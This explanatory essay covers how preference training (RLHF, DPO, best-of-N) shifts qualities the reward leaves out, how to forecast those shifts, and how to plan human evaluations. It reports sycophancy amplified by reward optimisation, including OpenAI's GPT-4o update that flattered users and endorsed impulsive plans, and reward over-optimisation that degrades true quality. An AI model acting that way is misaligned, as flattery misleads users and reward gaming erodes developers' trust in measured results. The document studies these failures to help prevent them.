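Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a rule for predicting how training changes qualities the data left out. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the rule holds for any quality that can be scored from the prompt and the response.

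### How the optimal policy reweights responses

The forecast starts from the optimal policy behind DPO, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a weight $w = e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by the average weight $Z$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]$$

Shapira and colleagues write the weight as $e^{\beta r}$, so their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here.

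Now let $g$ be a response's score on some quality, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Its average under the optimal policy is a weighted average over the reference model's responses, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g\,w]/Z$. Subtracting the reference model's own average gives the change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g, w)}{Z}$$

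The numerator in the middle is a covariance, so the quality rises if the reference model's better responses on that quality tend to have larger weights, and falls if they tend to have smaller ones. This holds even if the reward model doesn't detect the quality.

For a yes-or-no quality that a share $p$ of the responses have, the change equals

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average weight of the responses with the quality and $m_0$ the average weight of those without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model has the quality half the time and zero when it always or never does. If a model always answers a question correctly, it has no wrong answers for the reward to favour.

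### One reward, three outcomes

Suppose the reward depends only on whether an answer sounds confident or hedged. Confident answers score $1.39\beta$ higher, which gives them four times the weight. Before training, 60% of the answers are confident and 60% are correct. Those two figures don't say how often an answer is both, and the result depends on that:

| Confident, correct | Confident, wrong | Hedged, correct | Hedged, wrong | Correct before | Correct after |
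|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 53.6% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 25% | 60% | 69.6% |
| 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% | 60% | 60% |

The first result comes from multiplying the two confident shares by 4. The four shares become 1.2, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which total 2.8. The correct ones make up 1.5 of that, or 53.6%.

In the first row, half of the confident answers are correct, compared with three-quarters of the hedged ones, so training the model to be confident makes it less accurate. In the second row, confident answers are correct twice as often as hedged ones, so the same training raises accuracy by almost 10 points, even though nobody rewarded accuracy. In the third row, confident and hedged answers are correct equally often, and accuracy doesn't change. Whether a quality left out of the preference data rises or falls depends on how it correlates with the reward. With these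 starting shares, correctness could end anywhere between 43% and 86%.

Confidence rises from 60% to 86% in every row, and the average reward rises by the same amount. A developer who watched only the reward during training couldn't tell the three cases apart.

InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA may have been a side effect of training. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that its reward model gave higher scores to hedged answers. If it did, and hedged answers repeat fewer misconceptions, truthfulness would rise even though the labellers put helpfulness first. Creativity could fall in the same way if raters tend to prefer familiar text.

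### Weak optimisation and best-of-N

When $\beta$ is large compared with the differences in reward, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the formula becomes simpler:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g, r)}{\beta}$$

For a yes-or-no quality, the direction of the change then depends only on whether responses with the quality have a higher average reward than those without it. In the example, this version gets both directions right but overstates the size of the changes. It predicts a fall of 8.3 points for the first row, where the exact fall is 6.4, and a rise of 12.5 points for the second, where the exact rise is 9.6.

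The average reward also connects the forecast to the preference labels. If the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, the gap in average reward between responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user equals the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing response, over pairs that contain one of each. Counting wins instead can give the wrong sign. If 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of the comparisons. But its average log-odds is −0.09, so weak optimisation would make the model agree less.

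A similar formula covers best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. The developer draws $N$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let $U$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than a given response. If ties never happen, the change is exactly

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

Only the ranking of the responses matters here, not the gaps between their scores. With $N = 16$, the top response has a weight of 16, a response at the 90th percentile has a weight of about 3.3, and the median response has almost none. In the example's first row, where ties are common, best-of-2 with random tie-breaking would lower correctness to 54.0%, close to the result of the 4-to-1 weighting.

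Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with the model instructed to support the user and 64 with it instructed to correct the error. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses that supported the user scored higher on average. When they used best-of-$N$ sampling on a different language model, sycophancy rose with $N$ on those prompts and fell on the others.

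A ready-made PPO model was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from. The best-of-N result is stronger evidence, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the responses. The PPO result is a little surprising, since most prompts had a gap in the other direction, but it doesn't contradict the theory. The average change depends on the size of each prompt's effect as well as its sign. Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction to the reward that would prevent the increase, but did not test it.

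### Rewards that mention only some attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when a machine optimises an incomplete reward without limit. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. Each attribute has a minimum, and a constraint limits the possible combinations, so more of one attribute leaves less room for the rest. The person gives the machine a reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine increases that reward until it approaches the highest possible value.

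Their first theorem shows that if a machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the machine could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the room this frees to raise one that the reward includes, and score higher, so the state would not have been final.

This need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Choose any level of utility $u$, however low. Optimising any incomplete reward will eventually bring the person down to $u$ or below if:

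- the set of states that are both possible and worth at least a given level of utility is compact, whichever level one chooses. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- the minimum of at least one missing attribute is low enough.

Compactness is also necessary for this guarantee to cover every incomplete reward. Diminishing returns, together with some technical conditions, are one way to get compactness. Returns diminish when the person gains less utility from spending further resources on an attribute the more of it there already is.

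Leaving a quality out of the reward can harm it because all the qualities draw on the same limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, the system maximizes it with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, and utility falls to 14.1. Without the shared limit, the system could have raised revenue and engagement without reducing diversity.

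The loss in this example stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity below zero would increase its square and use up the budget. Losses can be unlimited only if lowering a missing attribute always frees some of the budget, as the theorem assumes.

### How far the theorem fits language models

Preference training meets these conditions only in part. The qualities of a response don't usually compete for a limited resource, since an answer can be both confident and correct. But a 100-word summary with more enthusiasm has less room for caveats, and a model that already does as well as it can on two qualities may have to give up some of one to improve the other. A reward for confidence can also lower accuracy without any such trade-off, if the model's confident answers are more often wrong.

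The KL penalty also stops the optimisation early. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by $R$, no response can have more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times the weight of another, and the odds of any yes-or-no quality can't change by more than that factor. With 4-to-1 weights, a model that starts out 60% correct can't fall below 27%. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives a related limit on the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which is at most the gain in average reward divided by $\beta$. In the confidence example, the divergence is 0.16, so by Pinsker's inequality the rate of any yes-or-no quality can't change by more than 28 percentage points.

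Even with no penalty, correctness in the first row would fall only to 50%, the accuracy of the confident answers, because that reward does not favour wrong answers over correct ones once all the answers are confident.

Removing the KL penalty can be much worse for an agent that acts over many steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that must pass through a slightly costly state to reach a very valuable one that it can visit only rarely. If the learned reward mistakenly gives the costly state a twentieth of the goal's value, the agent stays there forever and gets the worst possible result. A model that writes one response under a KL penalty can't get stuck like this.

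However, the penalty does not guarantee an improvement. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty makes the optimal policy more and more useful. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to be light-tailed. The heavy-tailed case is also milder than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's bad case, because the model fails to improve but does not become arbitrarily bad.

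### When a useful reward becomes harmful

Light tails don't protect a model if the reward model's errors favour poor responses. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a model has three possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | Starting probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
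| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature, and response C has a lot of that feature. Even so, the reward looks good on the model's own responses, where its correlation with acceptability is 0.88. The weak-optimisation formula predicts that training will help, and at first it does:

| $\beta$ | Share of response C | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
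| Before training | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 |
| Close to 0 | Nearly 100% | 0.400 |

The starting value and the limit come from Gans, and the rows between them come from the reweighting formula. Light optimization pressure mostly moves probability from B to A, which is an improvement. Once B has almost disappeared, more pressure moves probability from A to C, because C has a slightly higher reward. When $\beta$ drops below about 0.008, the model is worse than it was before training.

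A result in the appendix of Shapira and colleagues' paper explains the reversal. As the pressure $1/\beta$ increases, a quality changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the *current* policy rather than the reference model. In Gans's example, that covariance starts positive and becomes negative near $\beta = 0.036$. The reversal can also go the other way. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreeing responses have the higher average reward but a few corrections have very high scores, so weak optimisation increases sycophancy and strong optimisation reduces it.

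### Where a trained model departs from the formula

The formula describes a policy that can assign any probability to any response, separately for each prompt. A real network has limited capacity and shares its parameters across prompts, so a confident tone learned on casual questions may carry over to medical ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that the actual change depends on the optimisation procedure and on how the reward varies across responses.

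The value of $\beta$ in a training script may also be a poor measure of how strongly the reward affects the model. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) trained small models with DPO and with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The versions of both methods it used discard the scale of the reward, so the models moved about equally far from the reference model whether the differences in reward were large or small. *Style-Debiased DPO* points out that training for too long can also move a model past the optimal policy.

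Other runs may never get near the optimal policy. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem for REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO developed, in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. During training, the average reward rises steadily, but the best response becomes exponentially rare, and the model then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. This happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty. If training stopped partway through such a run, the model's qualities could match neither those of the reference model nor those of the optimal policy. The problem is artificial, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

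Huang and colleagues' remedy is to replace the reference model with the latest policy at regular intervals. Each round of training then multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so $k$ completed rounds have the same effect as a single round at $\beta/k$. In Gans's example, one round at $\beta = 0.05$ raises acceptability to 0.857, but ten rounds lower it to 0.555. A developer who resets the reference model should therefore forecast the combined effect of all the rounds, using $\beta/k$ instead of $\beta$.

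For these reasons, the predicted direction is more trustworthy than the predicted size, and it is most trustworthy when it stays the same over a wide range of $\beta$.

### Estimating the covariance before training

A team that has a reference model and a reward model can make the forecast without training anything:

1. Choose prompts like those in the planned evaluation, and sample $n$ responses to each from the reference model.
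2. Score every response with the reward model.
3. Have people or a reliable checker judge the quality of interest without seeing the scores.
4. For each prompt, calculate the difference between the weighted and the plain average of the quality, and then average the differences over all prompts.

For one prompt, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta}(x) = \frac{\sum_i g_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\beta}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i$$

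A team that plans to use DPO can train a reward model on the same preference pairs just for this check.

The calculation compares responses only with others to the same prompt. Easy questions may receive both higher rewards and more correct answers, so a correlation over the whole pool could be positive even if reward and correctness were unrelated within every question. Training can't replace a hard question with an easy one, so the model can't gain from these differences between questions. A team that wants a single pooled covariance should first subtract each prompt's average from the rewards and from the quality scores.

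A forecast of how training will change a quality should not control for length, although audits of preference data often do, to find out whether raters liked the quality for its own sake. If longer answers score higher and contain more errors, training will increase errors whether or not the raters cared about them, and a forecast that controlled for length would miss the increase.

The number of responses needed depends on the strength of the optimisation. If every prompt looked like the first row of the confidence example, about 600 judged responses would estimate the 6.4-point fall to within 2 points. Small values of $\beta$ require more responses because a few high-scoring ones receive most of the weight. If the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2\beta$, a sample of 128 responses is only as informative as two or three equally weighted ones. At InstructGPT's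 $\beta$ of 0.02, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's weight by $e^{50}$, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the quality of the top response in each sample. A team with data from an earlier run can instead choose the $\beta$ at which the formula reproduces that run's gain in reward. Very small samples also bias the estimate towards no change, and with one response per prompt the estimated change is always zero.

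Rare responses are the hardest to account for. A sample of 16 would miss Gans's response C 72% of the time, and a sample of 128 would miss it 8% of the time. Scoring a response takes much less effort than judging it, so a team can score thousands of responses and judge the top few for each prompt in addition to a random sample. If the highest-scoring responses are worse than the typical ones, strong optimisation is risky even when the overall covariance is positive.

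When the quality is rare, the team can instruct the model to produce it, as Shapira and colleagues did with their agreeing and correcting responses. This gives a better estimate of the gap in reward, but it can't give the size of the change from training, which also depends on how often the model shows the quality without the instruction. The instructions may also alter the style, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging tone.

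PoEM is another way to preview the effects of training, for developers who already have several models trained from the same reference model on different rewards. Hamidieh and colleagues score a small set of responses with the new reward and find the combination of existing models that best predicts those scores. They then generate text from that combination, which people can evaluate. When the new reward was a mixture of the old ones, the method recovered most of the gain in reward that actual training produced, and in mathematics it came close to the trained model's accuracy and response length. The reward included those two qualities, however, and Hamidieh and colleagues did not test whether the method also predicts changes in qualities that the reward left out.

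The covariance check is also useful during training. A team can sample responses from a checkpoint, score them with the reward model, judge them for the quality, and calculate the covariance between the two. If factuality's covariance with the reward was positive before training but is negative at the checkpoint, further training on the same reward will probably start to reduce factuality.

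## Planning an evaluation around what the training signal measured

Auditing the preference data and forecasting side effects give a team a list of qualities that training should raise, lower or leave alone. The team can plan its human evaluation from that list before the tuned model has written anything:

1. List the qualities that the model's users need, including those that nobody collected labels for.
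2. For each quality, check whether the paired responses differ on it, whether the raters' choices followed the difference, and whether the reward model scores the better response higher.
3. Write down which way training should move the quality.
4. Choose an instrument: who judges which responses, and what question they answer.

### A table of dimensions

Suppose a team is tuning an assistant that will answer factual questions and help people write stories. Its raters chose "the more helpful response" in each pair. The team audits 500 of the pairs by having a second panel judge which response is better on each dimension. It also builds 200 test pairs per dimension in which the responses differ in little else, for example by changing a correct date to a wrong one. With invented figures, the plan might look like this:

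| Dimension | Pairs that differ | Raters chose the better response | Reward model prefers the better response | Expected change | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 410 of 500 | 72% | 78% | Rise | One overall choice, under the original rater instructions |
| Factuality | 60 of 500 | 55% | 52% | Small fall | People check claims against sources |
| Creativity | 40 of 500 | 40% | 38% | Fall | Separate judgements of originality and quality |
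| Harmlessness | 10 of 500 | 60% | 71% | Small rise | Yes-or-no judgements on risky requests |

Helpfulness is the only dimension the data clearly cover. For the other dimensions, the raters' percentages have margins of error of 13, 15 and 30 points, so they could reflect no preference. The reward model's percentages are more informative, with a margin of about 7 points. Factual errors barely affect this model's scores, and it scores the less creative story higher. It also scores harmless responses higher, though it can hardly have learned this from ten pairs. Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model and may keep some of its tendencies, so a team that changes the starting model should repeat this test.

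The expected change is estimated from the covariance check on the model's own responses, not from the edited test pairs. Here errors have almost no direct effect on the reward model's scores, but factuality should still fall a little because the high-scoring responses happen to contain more errors.

A reward model's score on a public benchmark can't replace these checks. *AIR* (2025) compares two models as labellers of DPO training pairs. One scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and the other 84.0. Training on the lower-scoring model's labels gave better results on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average. A reward model can therefore lead by ten points on RewardBench and still produce less useful training labels. The experiment doesn't show that benchmark accuracy is useless, because the two labellers also differed in kind, one being a specialised classifier and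 the other a general chat model.

Writing down the expected direction beforehand matters because people can explain almost any result afterwards. A team can attribute a fall in creativity to the lack of a creativity signal in the data, or a rise to training that generalised well. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, includes a check on whether developers recorded in advance what they would measure and which claims the results would support.

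### Evaluating what was trained or what users need

One view is that a fair evaluation should match the training signal. If the labels contained no information about creativity, we can learn little about the algorithm from a flat creativity score, because it had no creativity signal to learn from. Another view is that the evaluation should be based on users' needs, and that a mismatch with the training data is itself a finding.

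Some advice on experiments leans toward matched evaluation, though few researchers would defend it as a general rule. Lambert and Calandra recommend that anyone studying one part of RLHF hold the rest fixed, for example by using the same evaluation while comparing reward models. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends curated or task-focused tests for ablations (experiments that change one component at a time) and diverse open-ended prompts for judging how a model will do in deployment.

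There is more explicit support for basing an evaluation on what the model will be used for. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ask benchmark makers to justify a test by its real-world applications. OpenAI took this approach in its final evaluation of InstructGPT. Lambert and Calandra also lend support, since they think that matching the reward signal to the model's intended use is central to solving objective mismatch.

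They can consistently support both because a matched evaluation tests whether the method worked, while an evaluation of needs tests whether the model is fit for use. Each supports some claims and not others:

| Result | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| The tuned model wins on helpfulness under the training instructions | Training moved the model towards what the raters rewarded | The model is good for its users |
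| Creativity stays flat, and the labels had no creativity signal | This combination of data and algorithm did little for creativity | The algorithm can't teach creativity |
| Creativity falls, and the labels had no creativity signal | Training had a side effect on creativity | The raters disliked creative writing |
| Creativity stays flat, although the labels clearly rewarded it | The method failed to pass on a signal that was there | A different algorithm would have succeeded |

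A team that uses only matched evaluation can report success every time and never find out what it damaged. If it uses only an evaluation of needs, it can learn that the model is unsuitable but not whether to change the data, the reward model or the algorithm. A team deciding on a release can skip the matched evaluation more easily than the evaluation of needs, but a researcher comparing PPO with DPO needs the matched one.

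Researchers can also compare algorithms on a quality that the data left out, as long as they report the result as a side effect. They should compare models that have moved about equally far from the reference model. Otherwise, the algorithm that seems to preserve creativity may only have changed the model less.

### From a quality to a score

Any score for creativity depends on a chain of decisions, because creativity can't be observed directly. The relevant standard is *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality it is named after. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises a framework by Wallach and colleagues that separates the background concept, the systematised concept, the instrument and the measurements. For creativity, the background concept is everything people mean by the word. The systematised concept might be originality together with quality.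 The instrument is a rating form with instructions, and the measurements are the completed ratings. A team can make a mistake at any of these steps, and a larger sample reduces only random error in the measurements.

Evaluations often skip the early steps. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but this probably doesn't account for the low rate of statistical testing. Most of the qualities had several components, which Bean and colleagues recommend measuring separately. For creativity, separate scores would distinguish a bizarre but incoherent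 story from a polished cliché.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists kinds of evidence that a team can collect:

- **Content validity:** the test covers the whole quality and not just the part that is easy to measure. Trivia questions alone don't cover the factuality of long explanations.
- **Criterion validity:** scores agree with something outside the test, such as the number of errors that users later report.
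- **Convergent and discriminant validity:** scores correlate with other measures of the same quality and not with measures of unrelated ones. If creativity ratings correlate at 0.8 with word count and 0.2 with a second measure of originality, they are probably ratings of length.

### The baseline and the prompts

Measuring the effect of preference training requires comparing the trained model with the reference model as the baseline, using the same prompts and sampling settings. For InstructGPT, using GPT-3 as the baseline instead would have reversed the conclusion about hallucination. A comparison with a competitor's model may help with a purchasing decision, but the two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training.

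The mix of prompts also affects the result. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) defines the target win rate as a weighted average over prompts:

$$\mu = \sum_x p(x)\,\pi(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of prompt $x$ in the population of interest and $\pi(x)$ is the chance that a rater prefers the tuned model's response to it. Suppose the tuned model wins 70% of comparisons on stories and 40% on factual questions. It wins 62.5% overall if three-quarters of the prompts ask for stories and the rest are factual questions, but 47.5% if those shares are reversed, even though neither model has changed. In a matched evaluation, $p(x)$ should follow the training prompts, and in an evaluation of needs it should follow expected use. Reporting the win rate for each type of prompt lets readers apply their own weights.

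In both cases, the prompts should be new to the model. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough if the training data contain the same question in other words. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private, because developers who repeatedly improve their methods against a public test eventually overfit to it. They also found that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenient data, which makes it hard to know what population a score describes.

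### What raters should decide

Reusing the training instructions suits a matched evaluation. New instructions are better for measuring what users need, but they make it harder to tell why a result changed. To isolate the effect of the instructions, a team can have all raters judge the same responses, giving half the raters the old instructions and half the new ones. If the tuned model wins 65% of the time under "choose the more helpful response" and 48% under "put truth first", the gap comes from the instructions.

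Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Showing raters the same pair twice won't reveal these differences, because each rater may apply a personal definition consistently. Asking a few raters to explain their choices aloud is a better test. The instructions should also state what to ignore. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared answers to coding prompts on seven dimensions, including clarity and tone, after being told that correctness was not the criterion. A win in that study is evidence that an answer suits a type of user, but it doesn't show that the code runs.

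Raters can make one overall choice, judge each dimension separately, or do both. Separate judgements usually keep more information. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, raters compared recordings on five dimensions and also made an overall choice. An equally weighted sum of the five votes predicted the majority's overall choice 93.0% of the time, whereas the overall choice alone would not show how raters voted on each dimension. This figure may overstate how well separate judgements work, because someone who likes a recording overall may rate it higher on every dimension. Separate judgements can also miss a quality that wasn't on the form, so it makes sense to ask the overall question as well, with different raters.

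It also matters whether evaluators compare responses or score them one at a time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both ways and agreed with each other more when comparing, on all five dimensions. The gain was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour, which suggests that comparisons help most when a quality is hard to define. This is a reason to use comparisons for originality. But a comparison can't show how good either response is, so a model that wins 60% of factuality comparisons may still get a third of its facts wrong.

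*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) uses both ratings and direct comparisons. Three annotators scored 100 responses from 1 to 5 on five aspects of writing quality, in random order and without knowing which model or condition had produced them. A separate study collected direct comparisons on 30 pairs, with separate questions about following the brief and creative quality. The blinding and the separate questions are worth copying, but the comparison study was too small, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. It also used only one annotator per pair, so it could not measure agreement.

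### Experts, crowdworkers and model judges

Expertise is useful only if it helps a rater detect the quality being evaluated. Crowdworkers can say which explanation they found clearer, but recognizing a wrong drug dose may take a pharmacist. Experts also have tastes of their own, so a panel of novelists may not represent the people who will read the stories. To compare how well each group detects errors, the team can run a pilot in which it plants 40 known errors in otherwise good responses and counts how many each group finds. If crowdworkers find 10 and experts find 32, a null result from the crowdworkers would be weak evidence about factuality. If giving crowdworkers sources raises their count to 30, the cheaper panel may be good enough.

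Model judges need the same test, separately for each dimension. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a model with web access to find factual errors and had people independently assess the claims it had extracted. The judge and the people agreed on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people. A judge's agreement with people can therefore differ from its accuracy, so a team has to look at the disagreements to learn which side is wrong.

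More comparisons can mostly make up for a judge's random mistakes. If a judge picks the better response 80% of the time, a true win rate of 60% looks like 56%, and detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons. Systematic mistakes, such as favouring long responses, are worse because they persist however many comparisons are made. The worst judge for an evaluation of needs is the reward model or the model that labelled the preference data, because training has pushed the policy towards responses that model rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake.

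### Length and style

Preference training often makes responses longer and better formatted, and raters may give higher scores for this, whatever quality they are asked to rate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists superficial fluency and verbosity among the factors that can raise scores without any improvement in the ability under study.

The length control used in auditing preference data also works here:

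$$P(\text{tuned model wins}) = \sigma(c + g\,\Delta_{\text{words}})$$

The estimated win rate for responses of equal length is $\sigma(c)$. Suppose the tuned model wins 58% of creativity comparisons and writes 80 more words on average. If each extra word adds 0.004 to the log-odds of winning, length accounts for the whole advantage, and the tuned model would win about half of the comparisons between responses of equal length.

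This works only if the sample includes some pairs in which the tuned model's response isn't longer. If it is always 80 words longer, the data can't separate $c$ from $g$, just as the two-weight reward model couldn't separate style from factuality. In that case, the team can set a word limit in the prompt for both models, though that tests them under a condition users may never impose.

The length-adjusted figure is better evidence for a claim about creativity, but the raw figure is the right one for a claim about which model people prefer, because users receive the long responses at full length. An evaluation can report both without extra work.

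### How many judgements are enough

With 100 comparisons and an observed win rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points. The true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, so a paper that reports "no difference in creativity" on this basis has given only weak evidence that the models are equally creative. Lee argues that in human evaluation generally, an inconclusive result often means the study was too small, not that the models are equal.

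Power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to distinguish a true win rate from 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm:

| True win rate | 80% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 195 | 260 |
| 65% | 85 | 115 |

For 90% power, Lee approximates the required sample size as $n \approx 2.63/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the win rate's distance from 50%, so halving that distance quadruples the sample. Small differences are common. Among pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 judgements each, 17.6% had win rates between 40% and 60%.

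Lee recommends estimating $\delta$ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56% and a target of about 731 judgements. But with the pilot's margin of error, the true win rate could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. If it were 70%, 66 judgements would be enough, and if it were 50%, no number would be. It's safer to decide in advance what the smallest difference that matters is, and use the pilot to find problems with the instructions.

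To claim that training left a quality unchanged, a team needs a margin of error small enough to exclude the changes it cares about. Excluding changes of more than 3 points in either direction takes about 1,070 comparisons, even if the observed result is exactly 50%.

These figures assume independent judgements. If ten raters judge the same 100 pairs, and judgements of the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 judgements contain about as much information as 360 independent ones. Raters also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. They repeated 74% of the choices where they had first called a response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If every choice has the same chance of matching a person's settled preference, 68% agreement implies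 a chance of about 80%, which also raises the required sample by a factor of 2.8.

Rare differences reduce the useful sample much further. If only 5% of 1,000 pairs differ in factuality, only 50 judgements provide information about it, and the margin of error is about 14 points. If the tuned model is more accurate in 70% of those pairs, and raters always choose the more accurate response there but split evenly on the rest, its overall win rate is 51%. Detecting that takes nearly 20,000 comparisons. A team that first screens for pairs that differ, and asks raters only about those, needs 47 of them, which it would find among about 940 pairs. Lee's analysis supports this approach, since it found that concentrating judgements on certain prompts helps when a few prompts contain most of the information, but not when the information is spread evenly. The form should also let raters answer "no difference"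 on each dimension. Otherwise they have to guess on the other 950 pairs, and those guesses will obscure the 50 informative choices.

Testing many qualities or checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed, four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result. A team that runs a single test has about the same chance of a false alarm if it checks after every 100 judgements, up to 1,000, and stops at the first significant result. A team that wants to stop early should use a test designed for repeated checks.

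### How OpenAI missed sycophancy in GPT-4o

A large sample does not help if the test measures the wrong quality. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Real users had liked the new version when OpenAI tested it, but it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation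 based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI's teams reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's account doesn't include a training run without the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

The forecasting formula gives one reason why separate tests could have missed the problem. When optimisation is weak, the effects of different rewards on a quality add up, so several changes could each increase sycophancy too little to notice but have an obvious effect together.

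*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, as suggesting that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the response. Thumbs-up ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt. A hired rater has less reason to favor a response that praises someone else's business plan.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on checks by staff and A/B tests, in which a small share of users received the new version. The automated results generally looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in the A/B tests preferred the responses of the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager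 to validate the user and opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no deployment evaluation for it. OpenAI released the new version on the basis of the measured results, despite the testers' doubts.

In a table of dimensions, the row for sycophancy would have listed an expected rise, since users' ratings tend to reward agreement, but no instrument to measure it. The A/B tests were close to a matched evaluation because they recorded users' approval, much as the new reward did. They correctly showed that approval had gone up, and testing ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more certain of that.

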